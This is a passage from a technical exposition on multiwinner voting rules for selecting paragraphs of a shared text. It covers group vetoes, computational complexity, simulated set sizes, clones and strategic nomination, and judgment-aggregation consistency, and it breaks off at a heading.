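Kraiczy and colleagues meet both guarantees by adding a virtual tax on opposed items to the Method of Equal Shares. An item with more supporters than opponents costs its number of supporters divided by its supporters minus its opponents, and other items can't be bought. Candidates in A and C cost 1 each, while those in B cost 60/20 = 3. The 60 voters have six dollars between them and buy six candidates from C. The 40 have four dollars and buy four from A. Phragmén's rule with the same tax also provides the group veto and a weaker form of representation, in which the group's members need only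 approve ℓ winners between them. PAV can't be adapted in this way, because any rule that scores a set by how many of its items each voter approves and disapproves, and ever deducts points for disapproved items, violates the representation guarantee.

Voters give up nothing by opposing an item in this model, so they have a reason to oppose items they don't mind. If the 40 also voted against C, its candidates would cost 3 each and the 60 could afford only two winners. The 40 would still get their four winners, leaving four seats empty. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest limiting the number of votes against, as some online platforms do. They recommend the symmetric model for legislation and collections of statements, and the asymmetric one for representative bodies and participatory budgets. A common text belongs with the first group, because the 40 have less to complain about if C consists of paragraphs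 they are neutral about than if it consists of people meant to represent them.

### Binding guidelines on ranked ballots

Aziz and colleagues extend Moulin's core to sets of a fixed size k. Under their *proportional multiwinner veto core*, a group can veto v items if it has more than v · n/(m − k + 1) members, where n is the number of voters and m the number of items. If 33 staff members choose the code of ten binding guidelines for PhD supervision from 20 proposals, one veto takes more than 33/11 = 3 people, so four who rank the same guideline last can keep it out. Ten people who rank the same three guidelines at the bottom can keep out all three.

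A group can veto candidates even if its members don't agree on everything they dislike. In an example with six voters, six candidates and three seats, the first five voters all prefer a and b to c, d and e, but they disagree about f. Each veto takes more than 1.5 voters, so the five have three vetoes. They might need one for f, which leaves two for c, d and e. At least two of those three must therefore stay out, which rules out the set a, d, e. Two voters who rank f last can exclude it, so the only sets in the core are a and b together with one of c, d and e.

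Such a set always exists. To find one, the group can pick a single winner with a veto procedure like the one described for the three drafts, set that item aside, and repeat the procedure on the rest. Running the procedure only once and keeping the last k items can produce a set outside the core.

Ordinary proportional representation can also protect groups from items they reject. Suppose ten guidelines are to be chosen out of twenty. If every voter reverses their ranking, electing ten items with the reversed ballots selects the guidelines to leave out. A rule that represents groups fairly in that election protects them from unwanted guidelines in the original one. Aziz and colleagues prove that the single transferable vote, the familiar ranked method in which votes move to a voter's next choice when a candidate is elected or eliminated, works here. The expanding approvals rule, a newer method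 with stronger guarantees in some other respects, does not. The same reversal applies to every such guarantee, so each theorem about including items has a counterpart about excluding them.

Checking whether a given set is in the core is *coNP-complete*, which means that no fast method works in all cases unless P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, is false. However, a computer can quickly check a specific complaint that a named group of voters has to accept too many items it dislikes, or that the set contains too many items from a named list.

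### When nobody fixes the length

When the number of winners is not fixed, a voting rule can trivially protect every group from items it rejects by selecting nothing. A veto guarantee is therefore useful only alongside some reason to include items.

Halpern and colleagues' veto points provide such a guarantee for approval ballots. They use the points to find a single winner, but their proof requires only that the winner has at most n points. A group could therefore accept every item with at most n points, and there is always at least one. In the running example, the totals are 1.6 for P1, 5.2 for P2, 6.8 for P3, 8.8 for P4 and 12 or more for the others, so the group accepts P1 to P4. Each of these paragraphs satisfies the guarantee by itself. If three of the ten voters each approved six of the eight paragraphs, they could keep out any paragraph that all three rejected, which they could not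 do under majority rule.

However, if nobody marks the whole pool, n is also the average number of points per item. The rule is then the mean rule with unequal weights, and it has the same strategic weakness. It also protects groups only from individual items, not from the selection as a whole. For example, voter 10 rejects all four paragraphs in the text, and voters 8 and 9 reject three.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also leaves the size open. It proposes a veto core that measures a group's blocking power against the number of voters who approve the item. A group with s of the n voters has a veto power of s/(n − s), so a tenth of the voters can block a ninth of the items, a quarter can block a third, and half can block everything. Small groups have only slightly more power than under Moulin's principle, but no item gets in without the approval of half the voters.

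The rules of Kraiczy and colleagues treat k as a ceiling, so a group can remove the limit by setting k equal to the size of the pool. The symmetric model then becomes the one in the previous section, and its guarantees carry over. The tax rules also keep their guarantees, but a larger pool gives every voter more money. If every blank in the running example counts as opposition, P1 costs 1.125 dollars, P2 costs 1.75 and P3 costs 3, while P4 cannot be bought because it has as many opponents as supporters. With 80 cents each, the voters buy P1 and P2, which leaves the six supporters of P3 with only 2.55 dollars. If someone adds a ninth paragraph that nobody approves, each voter has 90 cents, the six have 3.15 dollars left, and P3 gets in. With a large enough pool, every item with more supporters than opponents gets in, as under majority rule, and the group veto no longer restricts anything.

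The multiwinner veto core can be applied only once k is set, since a longer code gives each group fewer vetoes. In the department with 33 staff and 20 proposals, four people who all rank a guideline last can exclude it from a code of ten guidelines. It takes six people if the code has 15 guidelines and twelve if it has 18. If the code includes all 20, nobody can exclude anything. The core contains sets of every length, so it gives no reason to prefer one length to another, and a majority that also chose the length could weaken other people's vetoes by voting for a longer code.

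*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) removes part of this difficulty by putting all the items in a single order that respects the vetoes at every possible cut-off. The first item has to satisfy Moulin's original condition, and the requirement becomes weaker further down the list. Eleven of the 33 staff could object to a guideline in first place if at most six guidelines, including that one, were ranked at or below it by at least one of the eleven. For a guideline in eleventh place, the limit would be three. The order also protects groups against several disliked items appearing near the top together, and the paper shows how to compute it quickly. A department could then adopt the first eight or the first twelve guidelines without recalculating.

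It would still have to choose between eight and twelve, and ranked ballots can't help with that, because a voter may accept a guideline they rank last of 20 or reject one they rank fifth. A ballot that combined a ranking with an approval cut-off would show which guidelines a voter accepts, but the guarantees for ranked ballots don't use a cut-off.

Even when the number of winners is fixed, the obvious inclusion and exclusion guarantees can't always hold together, because one group may be large enough to insist on an item that another is large enough to exclude. Aziz and colleagues leave open whether weaker versions of the two guarantees could always hold together.

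## How hard each rule is to compute and how large a set it returns

With ten voters and eight paragraphs, a computer can check all 256 possible texts in an instant. But each additional paragraph doubles the number of texts. At a billion texts per second, checking them all takes about a millisecond for 20 paragraphs, 18 minutes for 40 and 37 years for 60. With a long list, a group can use a rule only if a computer can find the result without checking every text.

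### Easy and hard problems

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for thousands of other problems, many of them in scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found one and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the outcomes of many actual votes may still be easy to compute.

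A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time that may grow very fast with one quantity, such as the number of voters, but only polynomially with the size of the input. When that quantity is small, the problem is manageable even if everything else is large.

Faliszewski and colleagues worked out which open-size rules are hard, and Lackner and Skowron collect the results for a fixed number of winners, k.

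| Rule | Finding a winning set | What helps if it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas, majority, net approval | polynomial time | |
| Mean rule, First Majority, gap rules | polynomial time | |
| Net approval divided by a power of the set's size | polynomial time | |
| One-half threshold | NP-hard | few items or few voters |
| Smallest representing set | NP-hard | few items or few voters, greedy method |
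| Minimax | NP-hard | few items or few voters, similar ballots |
| PAV and Chamberlin–Courant (fixed k) | NP-hard | few items or few voters, greedy method |
| Phragmén's sequential rule, Method of Equal Shares (fixed k) | polynomial time | |

### Why rules based on scores are easy

If a set's score is the sum of its items' scores, the best set of size k consists of the k top-scoring items. A program can therefore sort the m items, take the top k for each k from 0 to m, and compare these m + 1 sets. In the running example, it compares nine sets instead of 256. The same method works when the sum is divided by a power of the set's size, because all sets of the same size have the same divisor.

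Aziz and Walsh (2015), in *Algorithms for two variants of Satisfaction Approval Voting*, show that the method still works when the items' scores depend on the size of the set. The program only has to recalculate the scores and sort again for each size. In one variant, a voter's contribution to a set is the number of items in it that they approve, divided by the size of the set or the length of their ballot, whichever is smaller. In the running example, P4 beats P5 by 5/3 to 4/3 when the set has three items, but they tie at 5/4 when it has four.

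### Why the smallest representing set is hard to find

The proof uses *Set Cover*, which is NP-hard. Suppose a city wants to know whether it can build fire stations on at most k of the available sites so that every district is within reach of a station. In the corresponding election, each site is an item and each district is a voter who approves the sites that can reach it. A set of items gives every voter something they approve exactly when stations at those sites reach every district. A fast algorithm for finding a smallest representing set would therefore also solve Set Cover quickly.

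Finding a smallest set that gives every voter at least one approved item is hard even if every voter approves only two items. Deciding whether a particular item belongs to some smallest set is also hard. Faliszewski and colleagues show that it is complete for a class of problems that may require answering several NP-hard questions in a row. One first has to find the smallest possible size, by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and then determine whether a set of that size can include the item. Someone whose paragraph was rejected can quickly confirm that the announced text gives every voter something, but confirming that no shorter text would do so may take as long as the original computation.

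Knowing that the winning set is small doesn't make it much easier to find. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five paragraphs from a thousand, and Lackner and Skowron report that a method whose running time grows steeply only with k, the number of items chosen, is unlikely to exist for Chamberlin–Courant or minimax.

### The one-half threshold and other ways of counting

The one-half threshold rule picks the set that maximizes the number of voters who approve at least half of its items. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether some non-empty set satisfies every voter. Their proof again starts from a Set Cover problem, with an item for each site, and adds k filler items. One voter approves exactly the fillers and another exactly the sites, so a set that satisfies both must contain equal numbers of each. Voters 1 and 10 impose the same kind of balance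 in the running example.

For each district there are k more voters. Each of them approves the sites that can reach the district and all the fillers except one, and each leaves out a different filler. Suppose a set contains five fillers and five sites. For any district, one of its voters leaves out a filler that is in the set, so that voter approves only four of the five fillers. To reach half of ten, the voter must approve at least one of the five sites. The five sites therefore reach every district. Conversely, any five sites that reach every district satisfy everyone when combined with five fillers. (The published proof picks a filler outside the set at this step, but the argument needs one inside it.)

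Net approval is easy to compute because each item adds the same amount to a set's score whatever else the set contains. Faliszewski and colleagues show that changing how approvals and disapprovals count can remove this advantage. In their example, each voter gives a set 4 points if they approve at least one of its items, then subtracts 1 point if it contains exactly one item they don't approve, or 2 points if it contains two or more.

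Finding the best set under this rule is NP-hard. The proof uses a stricter variant of Set Cover, in which the chosen sites must reach every district exactly once. Each district has two voters who approve the sites that can reach it and a third who approves all the other sites. When at least six sites are chosen, a district's three voters together give 7 points if exactly one chosen site reaches the district, 6 if several do and 0 if none does. The total can reach the maximum of 7 points per district only if some set of sites reaches every district exactly once.

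The theorem concerns one artificial rule, and the winner may be easy to compute under other uneven ways of counting. Still, a group that wants to give less credit for each further approved paragraph should check whether it can compute the winner.

### A huge pool and a small panel

Two items are of the same type if the same voters approve them. Items of the same type are interchangeable, so a rule that treats all items alike can be computed from the number of items of each type. With n voters there are at most 2^n types, however large the pool. If five people vote on a million paragraphs, the approved paragraphs fall into at most 31 types. A smallest representing set contains at most five paragraphs, no two of the same type, so a computer has to check at most 206,367 combinations.

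Faliszewski and colleagues mention another method, which tries every way of dividing the voters into groups and checks whether each group has an item that all its members approve. Ten voters can be divided in 115,975 ways, so the method is quick even with a very large pool of items, but 20 voters can be divided in about 52 trillion ways.

The one-half threshold requires more care, because a winning set may contain many items of the same type. Faliszewski and colleagues use an *integer program*, a list of linear conditions on whole numbers. One variable for each type records how many items of that type to choose. Another for each voter, v, is 1 if the voter must be satisfied and 0 otherwise. For each voter, the program requires

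(chosen items the voter approves) − (half of all chosen items) ≥ −(1 − v) × m.

If v is 1, the voter must approve at least half of the set. If v is 0, the condition always holds, because m is the number of items in the pool. The published version uses the number of voters instead, which is too small when there are many more items than voters. With ten voters and 100 chosen items, a voter who approved none of them would make the left side −50, and the program would wrongly reject the set because −50 is less than −10.

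The number of variables in the integer program depends only on the number of voters, so Lenstra's algorithm solves it in polynomial time when the number of voters is fixed. The same approach works for minimax, because a voter's distance from a set depends only on how many items of each type the set contains. Boehmer and colleagues also group items approved by the same voters to look for sets that satisfy EJR+.

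### Minimax

Minimax is NP-hard when the number of winners is fixed. It is also NP-hard when the number is open, because it is then the same problem as finding a string of zeros and ones whose largest distance from any string on a list is as small as possible. But with an open number, electing exactly the items on any one voter's ballot keeps the largest distance to a voter within twice the minimum.

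Suppose the best possible set is at most d steps from every ballot. Any two ballots are then at most 2d steps apart, because each is at most d steps from the best set. So any voter's ballot is within twice the optimal distance of every other ballot.

In the running example d is 4. Voter 7's ballot (P1, P2 and P5) reaches this distance, while voter 1's ballot is seven steps from voter 10's. A program can easily try every ballot and keep the best, but this doesn't improve the guarantee. For example, if there are two voters and they disagree on all eight paragraphs, each ballot is eight steps from the other, although a text halfway between them is four steps from both.

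With k winners, one can take any ballot and add or remove items until it has k. The best set also has k items, so if it is within d items of every ballot, this changes at most d items and gives a set within 3d of every ballot. According to *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting* (2014), LeGrand and colleagues proved this guarantee, Caragiannis and colleagues reduced the factor from 3 to 2, and a further algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, though its running time rises steeply with the required precision.

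An exact answer is feasible if the ballots are similar. Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues (2016) show in *Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting* that an earlier algorithm is essentially the best possible under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Its running time grows like d^(2d), where d is the largest number of items on which any ballot differs from the winning set. That factor is 65,536 for d = 4 and 10^20 for d = 10. On a long list, even if voters broadly agree, some ballot will probably differ from the winning set on more than ten items.

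### Proportional approval voting

A short integer program also describes PAV for a fixed k. It has one variable for each item, which is 1 if the item is chosen, and k variables for each voter, worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The number of a voter's variables set to 1 equals the number of chosen items that the voter approves. Because the earlier variables are worth more, maximizing the score sets them to 1 first. The open-size version from earlier differs only in dropping the condition that fixes k and also counting the unapproved items that are left out.

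Faster methods can fall short of the best PAV score. The forward greedy rule, which adds the most valuable item at each step, reaches at least 63 per cent of it. Papasotiropoulos proves that the reverse method used by LiquidFeedback can reach only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best score. The reverse method does better when it has few items to remove or when ballots are short. If nobody approves more than b items, it reaches at least 1/b of the best score.

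The best guarantee a polynomial-time algorithm can give is about 79 per cent of the highest possible score, unless P = NP. In the running example with k = 3, an algorithm with that guarantee could return a text of P1, P5 and P8, which scores 12 out of a possible 14.83 although only voter 10 approves P8. A high score doesn't guarantee proportionality. Peters, Vaish and Yadav (2026) show in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* that the first algorithm to reach 79 per cent can violate even justified representation.

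Local search avoids this problem. It starts with any k items and swaps a chosen item for an unchosen one whenever that raises the PAV score. Any set that no swap can improve satisfies EJR+, though its score may be only two-thirds of the best. *A Lower Bound for Local Search Proportional Approval Voting* (2024) shows that the number of swaps can grow faster than any polynomial. Requiring every swap to add at least 1/(2k²) points limits the number of swaps to 2k² for each point of the maximum score, and the result still satisfies EJR+. Peters and colleagues combine the two approaches in an algorithm that first finds a set with a score of at least 79 per cent of the best, then improves it by swaps until it also satisfies EJR+.

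PAV and the other Thiele methods can be computed exactly in polynomial time when the voters can be put in a line so that each item's supporters are next to one another. *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues, 2026) proves this, which had been an open question for years. Pasin Manurangsi and Krzysztof Sornat proved it independently, in a collaboration between humans and AI. In the running example, with the voters in numerical order, only P7 breaks the pattern, because its supporters are voters 6 and 9. Chamberlin–Courant is also a Thiele method, so in elections with this structure one can find the smallest representing set in polynomial time by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

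### Checking whether a set is proportional

A set fails justified representation if n/k or more supporters of some item approve nothing in the set. A program can check this by counting those supporters for each item. Lackner and Skowron report that checking EJR or PJR is coNP-complete, so a program may have to search through a very large number of possible groups.

The stricter EJR+ is easier to check because its groups need to agree on only one omitted item. For each omitted item and each ℓ, the program counts the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ chosen items, and the set fails if there are at least ℓ × n/k of them. For example, P1, P2 and P3 satisfy EJR+ with k = 3. Only one supporter of P5 approves none of these paragraphs, and a claim to one paragraph needs four. Three of its supporters approve fewer than two, and a claim to two paragraphs needs seven. The other omitted paragraphs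 don't produce a valid claim either.

Finding a proportional set can be easier than checking one that somebody else proposes, since the Method of Equal Shares needs only polynomial time.

### What solvers can do

Lackner and Skowron say that NP-hardness alone is no reason to avoid a rule. They recommend using integer programs with commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX. Their Python library, abcvoting, includes integer programs for PAV and minimax.

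A 2025 programming competition gives some idea of what exact methods can solve. The task was *Hitting Set*, which asks for the smallest selection that contains at least one item from every set on a list. If the sets are ballots, the answer is the smallest representing set. Grobler and Siebertz, in *The PACE 2025 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge*, report that the two best programs each solved 79 of 100 test problems, with 30 minutes and one processor core per problem. Each problem based on road maps, social networks or logic puzzles was solved by at least one program. The 15 that no program solved were all random networks in which most links join neighbours and a few lead elsewhere.

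These problems did not come from elections, but they suggest that a problem's structure affects its difficulty as much as its size does. If an exact answer takes too long, the greedy method always finds a representative set, with at most about ln n times as many items as the smallest one, where n is the number of voters. For 100 voters, that limit is a factor of 4.6, though the simulated sets were much closer to the minimum.

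### How many items the rules choose

The table shows how many items each rule chose in the simulations by Faliszewski and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which 20 or 100 voters each approve each of 20 items with probability one half. The figures are averages across 10,000 elections, with the standard deviation. The last column gives the number of paragraphs each rule chooses in the running example.

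| Rule | 20 voters | 100 voters | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds quota | 1.02 ± 1.01 | 0.01 ± 0.09 | 2 |
| Top scorers only | 1.52 ± 0.89 | 1.20 ± 0.50 | 1 |
| Net approval divided by size^0.9 | 1.52 ± 0.89 | 1.50 ± 0.78 | 1 |
| Smallest representing set | 2.63 ± 0.48 | 4.08 ± 0.26 | 2 |
| Greedy representing set | 2.75 ± 0.46 | 4.55 ± 0.53 | 2 |
| One-half threshold, smallest winner | 2.75 ± 1.33 | 2.05 ± 0.34 | 2 |
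| Net approval divided by size^0.5 | 5.57 ± 2.14 | 5.57 ± 2.18 | 2 |
| Approvals divided by size^0.9 | 5.63 ± 3.02 | 14.67 ± 2.75 | 1 |
| One-half threshold, largest winner | 7.68 ± 3.27 | 2.20 ± 0.78 | 6 |
| Majority (net approval, smallest winner) | 8.25 ± 2.19 | 9.19 ± 2.23 | 3 |
| First Majority | 9.51 ± 0.43 | 9.50 ± 0.25 | 3 |
| Approvals divided by size^0.5 | 19.74 ± 0.52 | 20.00 ± 0.00 | 6 |

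The row for top scorers appears only in Faliszewski and colleagues' preprint, but the version published in 2020 keeps the other figures. The average of 1.02 for the two-thirds quota seems slightly too low. An item passes if at least 14 of 20 voters approve it, which has a probability of 5.8 per cent, so the average should be 1.15. The majority figures match exact calculation. For the one-half threshold with 20 voters, the published text gives 2.84 and 7.52 where the table has 2.75 and 7.68, so small differences between rows mean little.

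With 100 voters, the two-thirds quota chooses almost nothing because the share of voters who approve each item tends to get closer to one half as the electorate grows. The quota is 14 approvals with 20 voters, which is 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and 67 with 100 voters, which is 3.4 above it. Majority rule chooses slightly more items with 100 voters because exact ties, which the smallest winning set excludes, are rarer. First Majority chooses items that together have just over half of all approvals, so it takes about half of the items when all scores are similar.

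Under the one-half threshold, the average size of the largest winning sets falls from 7.68 items with 20 voters to 2.20 with 100. A voter who marks items at random has a 75 per cent chance of approving at least half of a two-item set, but only a 69 per cent chance of approving at least half of a four-item set. With 20 voters, chance variation can offset this difference, so sets of many sizes satisfy everyone, but with 100 voters pairs nearly always win.

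### What random ballots can show

Simulations like these show how a rule behaves when the votes contain no information about which items are better. One of the rules that divide plain approvals by a power of the set's size chooses 6 items with 20 voters and 15 with 100, even though opinion has not changed, which is why it is so hard to tune. The result of majority rule depends heavily on how freely people approve. With 20 voters, it would choose an average of 0.3 of the 20 items if each voter approved each item with probability 0.3, and 19 if that probability were 0.7.

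The simulations can't show how many items a rule would choose when some are more popular than others. Suppose ten of the 20 items each appeal to 80 per cent of people and the other ten to 20 per cent. A two-thirds quota then chooses 9.1 items on average with 20 voters and almost exactly ten with 100. Adding voters makes the set larger and more accurate in this example, whereas in the table it leaves the set empty.

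Independent voters also form no groups, so the smallest representing sets stay small. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore ran a second model, in which each ballot cast makes identical ballots more likely later. The sizes of the sets changed much less with the strength of this imitation than with the probability of approval. But this model, too, favours no item in advance, and each voter approves half of the pool on average. In a real vote, the Game Theory Society's election, majority rule would have chosen five of the 24 candidates, far fewer than the half or so expected from random ballots.

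## When items are added, copied, in conflict or too long together

Under many rules, adding paragraphs to an open pool changes which of the existing ones get in. Suppose someone adds four paragraphs that nobody approves to the running example. Or suppose someone adds two exact copies of P1, each with the same nine approvals as the original.

| Rule | Original pool | Four unapproved paragraphs added | Two copies of P1 added |
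|---|---|---|---|
| Strict majority | P1 to P3 | P1 to P3 | P1 three times, P2, P3 |
| Half the top score | P1 to P4 | P1 to P4 | P1 three times, P2 to P4 |
| Largest Gap | P1 | P1 | P1 three times |
| First Majority | P1 to P3 | P1 to P3 | P1 three times, P2 |
| Size Priority from 3 | P1 to P3 | P1 to P3 | P1 three times |
| Mean rule | P1 to P4 | P1 to P5 | P1 three times, P2, P3 |
| Net satisfaction approval | P1 to P4 | P1 to P6 | P1 three times, P2, P3 |
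| PAV for three items | P1, P2, P5 | P1, P2, P5 | P1 three times |

The four unapproved paragraphs lower the average score from 4.625 to 37/12 = 3.08, so P5 gets in under the mean rule with four approvals. Thirty such paragraphs would bring the average below 1, and even P8 would get in. Adding two copies of P1 instead raises the average to 55/10 = 5.5, and P4 drops out. One copy would have been enough to remove P4, and four would also remove P3.

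First Majority no longer selects P3, because the three versions of P1 now hold 27 of the 55 approvals and adding P2 brings the total to 34, which is more than half. Under a quota, the copies don't affect whether the other paragraphs are selected, but the text now repeats itself.

### Which rules withstand additions

Lackner and Maly turn these two tests into axioms. *Independence of Losing Alternatives* requires the result to stay the same when an unchosen item is removed. *Resistance to Clones* requires that a copy of an item be chosen exactly when the original is, and that adding the copy change nothing else. Of the rules they compare, only four meet both axioms: quotas, thresholds relative to the top score, First k-Gap, and choosing only the top scorers.

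Under other rules, adding a single losing paragraph can change the result. If three paragraphs have 3, 2 and 0 approvals, Largest Gap chooses the first two. If someone adds a paragraph that only its writer approves, the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Largest Gap chooses only the first. First Majority changes the other way, from the first paragraph alone to the first two. In the running example, seven people could get P4 chosen under First Majority by each writing a paragraph and approving only their own. The total number of approvals would rise to 44, and the 22 approvals of P1 to P3 would no longer be more than half.

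Neither axiom covers an added paragraph that is selected and isn't a copy. In the running example, a new paragraph with eight approvals closes the gap below P1, and First 2-Gap then returns all nine paragraphs instead of P1 alone. Adding a platitude that all ten voters approve raises the top score to 10, so P4 no longer has more than half of the top score. If the group divides net approval by the square root of the set's size, adding the same platitude removes P2, which seven of the ten voters approve. Quotas are the only rules in the table that no addition can affect, as long as the voters keep their marks on the existing paragraphs.

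A group could require sponsors before a paragraph enters the pool, which would keep out the least popular additions. The result of the mean rule also depends on this requirement. If the running example had required three approvals for entry, P7 and P8 would have stayed out, the average of the remaining six scores would have been 5.67, and P4 would no longer have been selected.

### Copies and proportional shares

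Copies affect proportional rules more. With two copies of P1 added and k = 3, PAV chooses all three versions, because nine voters each contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, for a total of 16.5. Two versions of P1 with P2 score 15.83, and P1, P2 and P5 still score 14.83. Phragmén's sequential rule also chooses all three versions of P1. The Method of Equal Shares buys two versions and then has too little money left for a third item.

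Whether this is a mistake depends on the items. *COWPEA (Candidates Optimally Weighted in Proportional Election using Approval voting)* (2023) calls candidates clones if they are on exactly the same ballots, and requires that cloning generally not help or harm any faction, except one with too few candidates to fill its proportional share. Nine of the ten voters deserve 2.7 of three seats, so if P1 were a person, electing two colleagues with the same supporters would be reasonable. But a reader gains nothing from reading the same paragraph again, so the credits of 1/2 and 1/3 don't correspond to any benefit. A group that uses a proportional rule to choose texts has to remove duplicates first.

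Under the open-size Method of Equal Shares, each decision costs a dollar, and the supporters of P1 have to pay for all three versions. After the early decisions, the six supporters of P3 have 99.4 cents between them, so they cannot buy it. A tie-break then determines whether the text gains P5 or loses P3.

### Near-copies and strategic nomination

People rarely submit exact copies, but Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that someone can easily add a near-duplicate when the candidates are drafts of an organization's guiding principles. Adding candidates to change the result is called *strategic nomination*. The economist Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the axiom of *independence of clones* for ranked ballots in 1987, recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

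Adding a rival wording does no harm if voters approve both versions. But voters who want only one version in the text have a reason to approve only one. If five of P1's nine supporters approve the original and the other four approve a new wording, neither version has a strict majority of the ten voters, although nine want one or the other.

The group can avoid this by grouping the two wordings, counting the nine voters who approve at least one, and then choosing the wording with more approvals. Berker and colleagues study a similar two-step idea, *composition consistency*, for ranked ballots with one winner. Independence of clones requires only that cloning a candidate not change whether one of the clones wins. Composition consistency also determines which clone wins, by applying the rule first to the groups of clones and then within the winning group. Several well-known rules that are independent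 of clones fail this stricter test, but Berker and colleagues show how to modify any rule that treats candidates alike so that it passes.

These guarantees cover perfect clones, which every voter ranks next to each other. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves that with four or more candidates, none of the three clone-proof rules he studies keeps its guarantee for near-clones, however close the two candidates are to being perfect clones. But in Scottish local elections, small deliberating groups and figure skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner.

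Elections with several winners can reward cloning. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) adds artificial clones to real ranked ballots. Under bloc voting, in which each voter supports as many candidates as there are seats, it finds five elections in which a losing candidate and a strong clone would both have won.

Adding items can also change the winners when the number of marks is capped. *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011) examines rules that count each voter's top K candidates as approved. It finds that any candidate with at least one approval could still be among the winners if enough new candidates joined, because the newcomers can take rivals' places in the top K.

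Someone therefore has to identify the duplicates, which is hard to do from the ballots. In *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) measure how far two items are from being clones by counting the voters who approve exactly one of them. Exact clones are easy to find this way, but sorting a pool into groups of near-clones is NP-complete even if the items in a group may differ by only one voter, unless each group has at most two items.

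P5 and P6 differ by one voter in the running example, but so do P2 and P3, and P3 and P4. The ballots can't show whether two such paragraphs repeat each other or make separate points that appeal to the same people. The measure can also pair unpopular items that no voter approves together, because nearly everyone leaves both blank. Delemazure and colleagues suggest comparing only items whose approval scores lie within a certain range.

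People or software therefore have to compare the texts, and whoever does this gains some influence over the result. For example, treating P2 and P3 as two versions of one paragraph would remove P3 from the majority text.

### When paragraphs contradict one another

A group can also end up with a text that contradicts itself, even if no voter does. Suppose three people vote on three paragraphs.

| | "We will hire staff." | "If we hire staff, we will charge a fee." | "We will not charge a fee." |
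|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Voter B | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Voter C | | ✓ | ✓ |

Suppose a text has three proposed paragraphs: there will be staff, there will be no fee, and having staff requires a fee. Voter A approves the first and third, voter B the first and second, and voter C the second and third. Each ballot is consistent, but every paragraph has two approvals out of three, so majority rule accepts all three and the resulting text contradicts itself.

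The field of *judgment aggregation* studies such cases. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces the problem to Kornhauser and Sager's work on courts. Three judges may find by majority that a contract forbade an action and that the defendant did it, yet also find by majority that the defendant is not liable.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the difficulty goes beyond majority rule. Suppose the group has to decide on two separate claims and on a third that combines them, such as "both are true" or "if the first is true, so is the second". Then no rule can meet all of these conditions:

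- It accepts any combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- It always returns a consistent and complete set of judgments.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It decides each claim only from the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

A common text can escape the theorem more easily than a court because it need not be complete. A court has to find the defendant liable or not, but a text can leave out fees, so high quotas are useful. List explains that if no contradiction needs more than k paragraphs, a quota above (k − 1)/k always gives a consistent text. With k = 3, any three groups that each contain more than two-thirds of the voters share at least one voter. If three contradictory paragraphs all passed, that voter would have approved a contradiction. In the example above, each paragraph has exactly two-thirds support, so a higher quota would reject all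 three.

When only pairs of paragraphs conflict, k is 2 and a strict majority is enough. Accepting paragraphs with exactly half of the votes is not safe, because each half of the voters could approve one of two conflicting paragraphs, and both would be accepted. A contradiction that involves ten paragraphs would require a quota above 90 per cent, so a tenth of the voters could block any paragraph.

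The majority text in the running example is consistent as long as voters 1 to 6 are, because each of them approves all of P1, P2 and P3. Rules that combine the wishes of different groups are more likely to select conflicting paragraphs. No voter approves both P3 and P5, so these two may well conflict, but adding four worthless paragraphs would put both in the text under the mean rule.

### Keeping the text consistent

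One remedy is to rule out contradictory sets beforehand and choose the best of the rest, as Fishburn and Pekeč's admissible sets allow. Choosing the set with the highest net approval then gives the consistent set nearest to the ballots, an approach List also describes. In the example about staff and fees, the three texts with two paragraphs tie, and each matches one voter's ballot. If 100 people had voted and the paragraphs had received 70, 65 and 60 approvals, the text would contain the first two.

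Someone still has to identify the contradictions, and people may disagree about what counts as one. The rule also drops the paragraph whose removal loses the fewest approvals, which may be the only one a minority cares about.

The group can instead vote on the paragraphs in order and skip any that contradict those already accepted. If it votes on staff first and the conditional rule second, it accepts both and leaves out the paragraph against a fee. If it votes on the fee first and staff second, it accepts those two and leaves out the conditional rule. Whoever sets the order can therefore manipulate the text. Going from general principles to details is easier to defend, since details usually depend on principles. Taking the paragraphs with the most approvals first would give the organizers less control.

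Deciding the premises first can produce a conclusion that nobody supports. List and Pettit give the example of three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so all three employees oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the conditions would commit them to the sacrifice.

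These remedies also lose the protection against insincere voting that quotas offer. As List notes, that protection depends on deciding each claim from its own votes alone. In the court case, a judge who wants to prevent a finding of liability could pretend to doubt that the defendant did what the contract forbade.

Some groups won't need a remedy. If the voters can be lined up so that each claim's supporters are all on one side of its opponents, the majority accepts what the middle voter accepts. With an even number of voters, it accepts what the middle two both accept. In the running example, where P7 is again the only exception, the middle two are voters 5 and 6, who both approve the three paragraphs of the majority text.

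### A limit on length

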